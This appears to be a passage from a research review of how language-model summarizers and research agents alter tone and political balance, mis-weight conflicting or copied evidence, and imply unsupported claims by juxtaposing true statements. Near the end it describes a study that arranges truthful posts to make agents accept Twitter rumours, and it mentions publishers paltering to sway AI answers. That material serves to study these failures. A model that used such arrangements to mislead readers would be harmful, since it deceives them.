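*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a summary changes the tone of its source. The study used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases, averaged over four models and both datasets.

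| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Alessa and colleagues describe these changes in tone as framing changes, though tone is only a small part of framing in Entman's sense. Complete reversals between positive and negative were uncommon. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries toned down praise.

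Summaries can change the labels of many texts without consistently slanting them in one direction. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the interviews, 11.3% of them stopped being negative and 8.7% became negative. The share of negative texts therefore fell by only 2.6 percentage points, although nearly a quarter of the labels changed.

Some of the changes counted in the 21.86% are also labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the star ratings for 92% of a sample of reviews. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time without any change in tone (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). That is roughly the rate of change reported for three of the four models on reviews. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a confusing review tends to have a confusing summary, so labelling errors likely produce fewer differences than this.

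One of the paper's examples shows how debatable the labels are. A customer praises a tablet's speed and apps, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary mentions the praise, the complaints and the return, and many readers would think it captured the review quite well.

### Summaries of the left, centre and right

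Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (a different Huang) tested whether news summaries favour a political side. Their FairNews dataset, released in April 2026, has 742 articles about 181 events. Every event has coverage from the left, centre and right, according to AllSides' ratings of the publishers. The researchers tested 13 open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

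Three of the study's five measures are equal fairness, ratio fairness and neutral tone, as described earlier. The other two concern named entities, such as people, organizations and places. Entity coverage is the share of the articles' entities that the summary mentions. Entity sentiment is how much the tone toward the two most frequent entities differs between the articles and the summary.

For each model family, the table compares the mid-sized model that the researchers preferred with the largest model. Lower scores are better for the gap, the distance and entity sentiment.

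| Model | Gap between sides | Distance from source proportions | Neutral sentences | Entity coverage | Entity sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.481 | 0.540 | 48.9% | 10.3% | 0.287 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.578 | 0.517 | 45.2% | 9.1% | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.590 | 0.413 | 44.1% | 8.2% | 0.287 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.613 | 0.420 | 41.7% | 6.7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.553 | 0.470 | 41.1% | 9.3% | 0.282 |
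| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.496 | 0.589 | 53.3% | 8.0% | 0.297 |

The mid-sized model did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, which supports the study's main claim that bigger models are not fairer. The stronger claim that mid-sized models are the fairest depends on which mid-sized model you pick. Qwen2.5 32B is also mid-sized, and it did worse than the 72B version on three of the five measures. Many of the differences are also small, and they matter less than the imbalance all 13 models shared. In each model's average summary, the share of sentences with the most common political label was at least 48 percentage points higher than the share with the least common one.

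The researchers also tested the models themselves for a lean, using events with equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. They reasoned that each side would make up a third of the output if a model had no lean. The centre made up only 4% to 22%, depending on the model. The right made up 38% to 66%, with the highest share in Gemma 3 27B's output. The smallest Qwen model leaned the other way, with the left making up 54% of its output.

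These numbers depend heavily on the classifier that assigned the labels. The researchers compared the summaries with an ideal of one third each, but it would have been better to compare them with the classifier's labels for the source articles. If the classifier rarely labels any text as centre, every summary will seem to lack centrist content, even one written by a careful editor. The publisher ratings add to the difficulty because an article from a centre outlet may consist largely of quotations from politicians on both sides.

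### Prompts against bias

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried four prompts to make the mid-sized models' summaries fairer. One told the model to avoid political bias, and another gave it the role of an unbiased summarizer. A third, structured prompt listed guidelines, such as identifying each stakeholder's view. The fourth supplied every publisher's name and political leaning.

The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvement, while the other prompts helped only some models on some measures. Supplying the publishers' leanings produced the largest gains in neutral tone, but those summaries overlapped least with the source articles. All three families also mentioned fewer of the articles' entities when prompted to be fair, which makes the gains in even-handedness a mixed success.

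Entity sentiment barely changed under any of the prompts. A model told to balance the parties could still describe a particular senator more harshly than the articles did. The researchers suspect that such tendencies are too deeply embedded in a model for prompts to change, but they did not test this.

They also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest summary from those the other models in that family had written. Llama's choices gave the sides more equal space. Gemma's were closer to the source proportions but worse on the other measures, and Qwen's made little difference. Alessa and colleagues had similarly mixed results with prompts. Telling a model to be an unbiased summarizer slightly reduced changes of tone for Llama 3 8B on interviews, but raised the rate of such changes from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama 3.2 3B on reviews.

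### The order of the documents

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found no sign that summarizers favour whichever source comes first. They compared random order with putting a left, centre or right article first, for 13 models and five measures. None of the 195 comparisons was statistically significant, and the average effect was tiny. If summarizers did favour the first source, an editor or a ranking program could slant a summary just by reordering its sources.

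Olabisi and Agrawal found large effects in their 2024 study of position bias. They summarized sets of 90 tweets, 30 each in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. They either shuffled the tweets or grouped them by dialect, and measured how similar the summary was to each group's tweets. The table gives the gap between the most and least similar groups for four of the seven language models that wrote new text.

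| Model | White-aligned first | African-American first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

BART and PRIMERA clearly favoured whichever group's tweets came first, and shuffling the tweets nearly removed the gap. The paper describes this pattern as consistent across all its models, but its figures for Claude 3 Opus don't show it. Claude's summaries were slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets in every order, so position can't explain the difference.

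Differences in the models and in the amount of text moved may help explain why the two studies' results differ. The strongest effects came from older, specialized summarizers, and the most capable model in the 2024 study showed almost no effect. FairNews events average about four articles, and the researchers controlled only which side came first, whereas Olabisi and Agrawal moved whole blocks of 30 tweets. A system that reads dozens of search results grouped by viewpoint would be closer to the tweet experiment, which nobody seems to have repeated on a current model.

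Neither study tested position within a document, which matters if every article explains the city's aims before the objections. Alessa and colleagues cut each source into thirds and found that summaries resembled the first third slightly more than the others. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. The effect is weak, and part of it may be legitimate, since people often put their main point first.

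The FairNews measures also don't capture which side a summary presents first, only how much of the summary belongs to each side. If a model reported the left's case first whenever the left's article came first, the order of the articles could change the summary's emphasis without changing any of the five scores.

### Drift toward the centre

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, January 2026) found too much centrist content, whereas FairNews found too little. The study tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 14B, Phi-4 mini and Qwen3 14B. Each model summarized 1,000 news articles, one at a time, in about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The articles were split evenly between left, centre and right. The models wrote four versions of each summary, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning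 or right-leaning, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled the results.

Summaries meant to be centrist were nearly always labelled "centre", but those meant to lean left or right often were too. GPT-5 produced a recognizably left-leaning summary 89% of the time when asked, but a right-leaning one only 61% of the time. Grok 4 was the most responsive, at 95% for left and 83% for right. When a summary didn't get the intended label, it was usually labelled centre and seldom the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, which is plausible but untested.

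The faithful summaries matter most here, because ordinary users don't ask for a slant. For the first five models in the list, the label of the faithful summary matched the label of the original article only 41% to 44% of the time. Most of this mismatch arises without any summarizing, because the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also often disagrees with the original labels when it reads the full articles. In a separate part of the study, it labelled 12,000 complete articles, again with equal numbers from each side, and its agreement with the original labels was 0.205 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since chance is one third here, it matched about 47% of the labels (1/3 + 0.205 × 2/3). Like the other commercial models, it labelled too many of those articles as centre.

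The evidence that ordinary summaries drift toward the centre is weak. There is better evidence that models resist requests for a strong lean, particularly to the right, although it depends on the same judge.

Different tasks, models and classifiers could easily account for the conflict with FairNews. Its models were mostly small and merged several articles, while the commercial models in the other study were much larger and condensed one article at a time. The unit of measurement may matter even more. If a two-sentence summary reports that Democrats praise a bill and Republicans attack it, a classifier that labels sentences, as FairNews does for equal fairness, might count one left, one right and none in the centre. A judge that reads the whole text would probably call it centre. Both findings would be correct, and a reader would call the summary balanced.

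Running both classifiers on both sets of summaries, and on the original articles, would show how much of the disagreement is real. The comparison would also be worth repeating with newer models. Liu and colleagues tested more recent models on multi-source news but did not look at political lean.

### Separating the model's lean from the effect of combining

A test on balanced input can show that a model's summaries lean toward one side, but not why. The model may be responding to that side's views or to another difference between the articles, such as length. To tell which, testers need to have the model summarize the same articles both individually and together.

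Suppose five articles support the car charge and five oppose it, and an auditor scores every text from −1 (wholly against) to +1 (wholly for). The articles average 0. The model's summaries of single articles average +0.1, so rewording alone adds a slight lean toward the charge. Its joint summary of all ten scores +0.4, and the extra 0.3 appears only when the model has to choose between articles.

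That extra amount could still reflect a preference about the charge, if the preference only matters when space is short. To check, the auditor can reverse the suspected feature. If the supporters' articles were longer, the auditor can prepare a second set with the same arguments in which the opponents' articles are longer. If the joint summary of that set scores −0.2 and the two influences simply add up, length accounts for half the difference between the scores, (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. The average of the scores, (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1, is the lean toward the supporters that remains whichever side's articles are longer. It matches the lean in the single summaries, which suggests a preference in the model, though the supporters' arguments might just be clearer.

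A real audit would need many topics and several runs of each, because one pair of summaries could differ by chance. Asking the model about the charge without giving it any documents is a simpler way to look for an existing lean, but that lean may have no effect when the model has sources to follow, or may affect only how it chooses between them.

None of the studies of political lean or tone has compared summaries of a single source with summaries of several. Kennedy and colleagues and Alessa and colleagues used one source at a time, while Huang, Maab and Yamagishi used several. Gemma 3 27B's output was 66% right-leaning on balanced input, and it might be just as right-leaning when the model summarizes a single article from a left-wing newspaper. The FairNews articles could be used to test this by running the same models again on each of the 742 articles separately.

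## How conflicting or repeated evidence becomes one verdict

A summary of the articles about the car charge can report what each side argues. But someone who asks whether a drug works wants a verdict, and the right one may not appear in any of the documents. Finding it requires synthesizing the evidence behind the sources' statements, which means knowing how precise each study was, how its patients were chosen and whether two papers describe the same patients.

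### Five inconclusive trials

Suppose five trials of a drug each find that it improves symptoms by 0.20 points, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Each of these results is 0.20 / 0.12 = 1.67 standard errors from zero, so all five trials report no significant effect.

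A system that uses vote counting, which means tallying the papers' conclusions, will write that no trial found a significant effect. The sentence is true and has five good citations, but most readers will take it to mean that the drug doesn't work.

A meta-analysis averages the five effects, weighting each trial by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, so that more precise trials count for more. The standard error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. For five trials with a standard error of 0.12 each, that is 0.12/√5, or about 0.054. The average effect is still 0.20, but it is now 3.7 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing, a result at least that far from zero would turn up about twice in 10,000 attempts. The correct synthesis is therefore that the drug has an effect, a conclusion that appears in none of the five papers.

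More evidence makes vote counting worse. If the true effect is 0.20, each trial of this size has a 38% chance of a significant result. Most of the trials will then be significant 29% of the time if there are five of them, and only 12% of the time if there are 25. The error also always runs the same way. On questions that researchers have studied mainly with small trials, a system that counts votes will lean towards "it doesn't work". (The drug reviews that produced a logical contradiction had a different problem, since each of them gave a firm yes or no. Here the information disappears when a paper turns its number into a yes or no.)

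Simple pooling assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects analysis lets the true effect vary between trials, and usually gives a larger standard error. If researchers left disappointing trials unpublished, pooling the published ones will exaggerate the effect.

### When the totals point the other way

Pooling also doesn't mean adding all the patients together. Suppose two hospitals each compare a new treatment with an old one and count the patients who recover.

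| | New treatment | Old treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Hospital B, severe cases | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Both hospitals | 250 of 500 (50%) | 370 of 500 (74%) |

The new treatment did better in each hospital but much worse in the totals, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because most of the patients who got the new treatment were in hospital B, where patients were sicker to begin with. A system that adds up the figures from both hospitals' reports would recommend the old treatment, and anyone could trace its figures to the sources. A meta-analysis compares the treatments within each hospital first and then averages the differences, which here are 5 and 10 percentage points in favour of the new treatment.

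Sometimes the totals are the better guide, though. With the same numbers, the first row could instead be patients whose blood pressure fell after treatment, and the second row those whose pressure didn't. The old treatment would then have lowered blood pressure in 400 of 500 patients and the new one in only 100 of 500. If lower blood pressure is what helps people recover, comparing patients within each row hides the main benefit of the old treatment, and the totals give the right answer. A system can't choose between the two readings from the numbers alone. It also needs information about how patients ended up in each row, which a short summary may well leave out.

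### Film reviews and Cochrane reviews

*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test whether summarizers do any of this implicitly. It used two collections in which the correct overall verdict is known.

One collection came from the website Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff write a short consensus for each film and publish the share of critics who liked it. The researchers trained a model to score the sentiment of summaries and compared its scores with that share. The correlation was 0.84 for the human-written consensus texts and 0.90 for GPT-4's summaries. The next best system was QT, a program that copies representative sentences from the reviews, at 0.79.

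The other collection had about 2,600 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organization that pools clinical trials. A program called RobotReviewer classified each summary by whether it reported a significant effect, and the researchers compared the result with the review's own meta-analysis. This measure was weak, since the two matched for only 68.6% of the human-written summaries. Only about a third of the reviews reported a significant effect, so always answering "no" would have done about as well. GPT-4's summaries matched 64.0% of the time.

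The order of the documents shouldn't change a verdict, so the researchers shuffled each set as many as 100 times. Most models' summaries of the same film became more or less favorable depending on the order, and some medical summaries switched between reporting an effect and reporting none. GPT-4's summaries varied less than those of most models.

Changing the mix of documents should change the verdict. DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and removed 10%, 20% and so on up to all of the positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones. The summaries changed too little, and tended to jump from one extreme to the other rather than shift gradually. GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68, below QT's 0.80. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized the original verdicts, in which case GPT-4's earlier score would overstate how well it used the reviews. When they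 removed trials from the medical sets so that the correct conclusion flipped, GPT-4's accuracy was 53.0%.

Their fix was to generate five varied summaries, estimate what the overall verdict should be, and keep the summary closest to it. If none was close enough, the system could decline to answer. This raised the film correlation from 0.78 to 0.88 for PRIMERA, a model built for multi-document summarization, and from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4. The target for films was the share of positive reviews, which is what the site's score measures, but the target for medicine was the majority verdict of the individual trials, which is vote counting. Given the five inconclusive trials, the procedure would discard a summary that correctly said the drug works and keep one that said it doesn't.

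### Newer models and medical evidence

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions about the reviews' findings. The possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60% of the time. Models were worst at recognizing an uncertain effect.

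DeepSeek V3 scored 92% on questions where every study alone supported the reviewers' conclusion and 41% on questions where none did. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were sorted. DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each study said alone, so questions it tended to misread would fall into the second group. Still, 41% is about twice what random guessing among five answers would give. The model sometimes reached conclusions it hadn't found in any single study, but not reliably.

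In *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), models wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the underlying studies. A panel of three models scored these against the published conclusions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 3.17 out of 5. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, the models wrote up the reversed findings and their scores fell to about 1. Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability, which is a fair worry for a system that might retrieve false material. But a faithful synthesis should report harm if every available study reports it.

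*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave later models a harder task, which was to find the eligible studies among 140,585 articles before writing a conclusion. Systems built on GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 reached the same overall direction as the published review (positive, negative or mixed) in 51% to 62% of 86 cases. With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the systems means little. Poor selection of studies explains some of the errors. Even when GPT-5.4 received only the correct articles, so that search could not be at fault, its reports listed fewer than half of them.

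None of these tests requires a model to do the pooling arithmetic explicitly. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an agent that does this by extracting the statistical results from each study, converting them to a common scale and running a random-effects meta-analysis. This is the better design for questions like the five trials, because code will calculate 0.12/√5 correctly every time. The remaining risk is that the agent extracts the wrong numbers or combines studies that don't belong together.

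### Web pages that disagree

Most questions have no set of trials to pool. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with an average of nine web documents on each. When given all the documents for a question, four models agreed with the majority of the documents 68% to 73% of the time.

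In a further experiment, the models read sets of documents that all contradicted their initial answer. Some sets contained different documents, and others contained rewordings of a single document.

| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: one document reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
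| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewordings changed more answers than different documents did, although different documents worked faster when they worked at all. Part of the gap may be due to clean prose persuading a model more than fragments do. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, while the different documents were paragraphs scraped from the web, and one of the published samples is just a bibliography entry.

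The effect weakened when the model already had one document from each side. Llama 3.1 then responded more to different documents than to rewordings, though some smaller models did not. This is encouraging for search systems that deliberately retrieve documents from both sides.

Noticing disagreement seems to be the easier part, since the models detected conflicts about 90% of the time. Some designs build on this ability. The one in *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) has a separate module write a "conflict report" before the system answers. But a model may not act on what it notices. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that when models had correctly rejected a proposed answer during a check, they still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases on one set of logic problems. Models' explanations of their answers are also unreliable. When Naphade asked Llama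 3.1 which document had mattered most to its answer, it was right 26% of the time.

### Three reports or one

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. We can calculate the effect of this mistake with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose the odds start even, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three repeat one original, they raise the odds only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

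Whether sources are independent depends on where their information came from. A grading rubric in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) groups sources by "evidence root". Two articles based on the same press release share a root, even if their wording differs. Two reporters who each interviewed witnesses to the same event have separate roots, because either could have caught the other's mistake.

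News reports from different outlets often share an origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample, most of the genuine copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndication. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed every test article that a language model had reworded.

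### Whether models discount repetition

Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true. In the columns marked "with note", the prompt also included a note that the reports all came from one story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with note | Three wordings | Three wordings, with note |
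|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and hardly responded to the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting 0% of the claims when given the note. Three copies of a report provide only as much evidence as one, so a correct discount would have brought its acceptance rate back to about 64%. Its rejections did not come from spotting lies, since the models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. When "unsure" was an allowed answer, it chose that for every claim with the note, which is much more sensible.

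Real sources often overlap without being copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test in which the correct discount for overlap is known exactly. Each source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. The correlation between the errors of reports from one source ranges from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (copies). The prompt includes all of this information. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports are worth, the probability they justify when starting from even odds, and the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

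| Correlation | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86.5% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74.1% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 68.8% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65.0% | 2.91 |

Even a modest correlation between reports removes much of the value of the extra ones. Haiku counted three pure copies as nearly three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.002 of the correct weight at both middle levels. They could reason before answering, while Haiku ran with reasoning switched off, so that setting may explain the gap as much as differences between the models do.

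Telling a model to count each source only once can make its answers worse. The instruction improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but worsened them when the errors were independent. It also worsened Opus's and Sol's answers in the independent case, because they followed it faithfully and discarded good evidence.

The best models can do the calculation when the prompt tells them which sources depend on each other, but they may not notice the dependence unprompted. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used real medical papers, including two about the same trial of the migraine drug erenumab. For each of three drug questions, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two further papers came from a different trial in all ten attempts. Yet when it had to combine the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration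 in all five attempts for each question. On two later questions, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. Five questions are too few to estimate how often the mistake occurs, but a research agent could easily make it, because the two papers have different titles and report different analyses.

Retrieval can create repetition even where the sources have none. Because retrievers work with passages, one long document may reach the model as several items. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented the same 160 words from one source as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small open models. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported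 by 9 to 32 points. Repetition can also override credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models stopped preferring the more credible source when the less credible one was repeated.

Kawada and Kellis found that successive pieces of evidence generally moved models by less than the sum of their separate effects. A model may therefore respond less to a second report even if it hasn't detected that the report is a copy. A fair test of whether models detect copies should compare their response to a copied second report with their response to an independent one.

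Two newspapers may print the same attendance figure because both copied it from the police or because their reporters each counted the crowd. If the articles would read the same either way, neither a person nor a program can reliably tell from their text alone whether they are one piece of evidence or two.

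## How true statements placed together imply an unsupported claim

An answer can weigh every source correctly and still mislead by putting certain statements side by side, as in the earlier example about the car charge: "The city introduced the charge in March. Shop takings fell in April."

### What readers add

The philosopher H. P. Grice used the word implicature for what a speaker means beyond what the words mean. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." He learns that she isn't going, although her sentence doesn't mean that. If he had asked about her plans for the day and she had given the same reply, he would have learned only that she was going to work.

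What a statement implies depends partly on the question it answers. "Shop takings fell in April" is just a statistic in an answer about the local economy, but in reply to "Has the car charge done any damage?" it implies that the charge caused the fall.

The order of statements can imply the order of events because people expect a speaker to tell things in sequence. The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* gives the example "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married", which most people take to mean that the love came first. Joining two statements can also imply that one event caused the other. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, uses Grice's approach to explain why "Tom ate the shrimp and got food poisoning" suggests that the shrimp made Tom ill, even though "and" doesn't mean "because".

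Many fact-checking systems start by splitting a text into atomic claims. Here the claims would be "Tom ate the shrimp" and "Tom got food poisoning". The split removes the implied link between the shrimp and the illness before checking begins, and both claims can be true even if the salad made him sick.

Two sentences can imply a claim that neither states, just by being placed together. For example, "The mayor used to work for a tram company. Revenue from the charge will pay for a tram line" hints at a motive. Some individual words also carry implications, including "but", "even" and "still", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A program could search an answer for such words, but it would miss the hint about the mayor, which doesn't depend on any of them.

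Grice's theory is about speakers who mean something by what they say, but it makes little difference here whether a language model means anything. Readers assume that a sensible writer had a reason for putting two facts together, and they'll assume the same of a generated answer.

### Misleading with the truth

People also do this on purpose. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. This differs from lying by omission, which is only failing to mention a relevant fact.

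In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Half the sellers could either admit the breakdowns or write, "This car has never had problems." The other half could either admit the breakdowns or reply that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before, in freezing weather. Admitting the breakdowns gave sellers a 30% chance of a $1 bonus, compared with 80% for the lie and 60% for the true but evasive reply.

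In the first group, 55% chose the lie, while 71% of the second group chose the evasion, even though it paid less. Participants also rated the evasion as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.12 for the lie. The researchers fixed the odds of a sale, so the experiment measures how willing people are to palter, not how well paltering works on buyers.

(One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of data fraud over other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her co-authors state that she had no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth did not know.)

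A publisher who wants to influence AI answers can mislead as the car seller did, using only statements that would pass a fact check. A summarizer can produce the same effect as paltering by accident. If it omits the two breakdowns for lack of space but keeps the smooth drive, its summary is as misleading as the seller's evasive reply.

### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids editors from combining fact A from one source with fact B from another to imply a conclusion C that appears in neither source. The policy calls this improper synthesis, and the rule also applies to facts from different parts of one source.

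The policy's example starts with the United Nations' stated objective of maintaining international peace and security. One version continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world", which implies that the UN has failed. Another continues, "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", which implies the opposite. Both versions present the same facts in the same order, and an editor could cite the same two sources for either. If those sources pass no judgment on the UN, the slant in each version is emergent.

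In a longer example from the policy, a writer called Smith accuses another, Jones, of plagiarism for copying references from someone else's book. An editor then adds that a Harvard writing manual requires authors to cite the source they actually consulted, but doesn't call it plagiarism if they fail to. This implies that Jones is innocent. The policy forbids the addition because no reliable source has made this argument about this dispute.

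The editor's reasoning might be sound. The rule is mainly about who may draw conclusions, and a volunteer-written encyclopedia has good reason to leave that to its sources. A research agent can't follow the rule as strictly, because the correct conclusion may not appear in any source, as with the five drug trials.

### Where legitimate combination ends

Even Wikipedia allows a good deal of combining. Its policy exempts routine calculations such as adding numbers, converting units or working out someone's age. *Combining sources*, a non-binding Wikipedia essay that explains the policy, adds that several sources can jointly support a statement that none of them contains in full.

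The *Combining sources* essay gives several examples of acceptable ways to use sources. A map of Canada is enough to support the statement that Alberta borders Saskatchewan to the east. A textbook can supply the definition of a technical term in a sentence whose main claim comes from a specialist journal. An editor may also recognize that two sources describe the same tram under different names.

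Both the policy and the essay are more cautious about statistics, because sources may count differently. For example, if the 2024 traffic count covers only weekdays and the 2025 count covers the whole week, the arithmetic behind the earlier 12% fall is still correct, but the conclusion may be wrong.

This suggests a test that also works outside Wikipedia. A reviewer writes down the conclusion readers are likely to draw, then checks whether it could be false even if every statement in the answer were true. If it could, the conclusion depends on an unstated fact that rules out that possibility. Combining the statements is legitimate if that fact is common knowledge or a source establishes it.

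| Statements | Conclusion | Missing link | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 cars a day in 2024, 88,000 in 2025 | Traffic fell by 12% | Both counts used the same method | The sources' notes on method |
| A map of Canada | Alberta borders Saskatchewan to the east | North is at the top of the map | Common knowledge |
| The charge began in March, and takings fell in April | The charge hurt shops | Takings would not have fallen anyway | A comparison with similar cities |
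| The UN aims to keep the peace, and there have been 160 wars | The UN has failed | There would have been no more wars without it | Research on wars it may have prevented |

An implied link is easiest to miss when it is plausible. Wiki Education's *No original research*, a training page for new Wikipedia editors, gives an example in which a government report shows that a factory paid a $6 million fine in 2003 for dumping hazardous waste in a river, and an ecology journal reports that an endangered frog in the same river went extinct that year. Neither source mentions a connection, but a reader who sees the two facts together would naturally blame the waste. The waste may well be to blame, but a disease could have killed the frogs before the waste reached them.

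A reader can quickly check whether an answer states a conclusion or only implies it by adding a denial of that conclusion. If the denial doesn't contradict the answer, the conclusion was only implied. Barb could have cancelled her implicature by adding, "But I might be able to leave early." Similarly, the answer about shops could continue, "Takings fell just as much in cities without a charge," which would remove the suggestion without contradicting anything. But adding "but traffic did not fall" to two comparable traffic counts that show a fall would contradict them.

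The method is less reliable when a contradiction is hard to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Tom's age is 67, but I don't know if that is prime", which sounds fine even though 67 is certainly prime.

### Rumours made from true posts

Language models read as well as write, so they may add missing links between true statements themselves. Hu, He and colleagues (a different Hu from the one who studied unfair document collections) tested this in November 2026 in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They use "narrative overfitting" for the mistake of treating a connection as established because it turns true fragments into a coherent story.

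They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter about six events, including the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the siege of a café in Sydney and the Germanwings plane crash. For each rumour, an automated procedure selected factual material from the same event and arranged it into posts meant to make the rumour seem true without presenting it as fact. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the posts and checked them against the record, so a few may be inaccurate.

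The researchers first had each of 14 models read the posts and give its interpretation of what had happened. They then revealed the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. They repeated this five times per rumour. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs, with Claude 3 Haiku the highest at 91.5%. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 3B at 55.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 42.4%.

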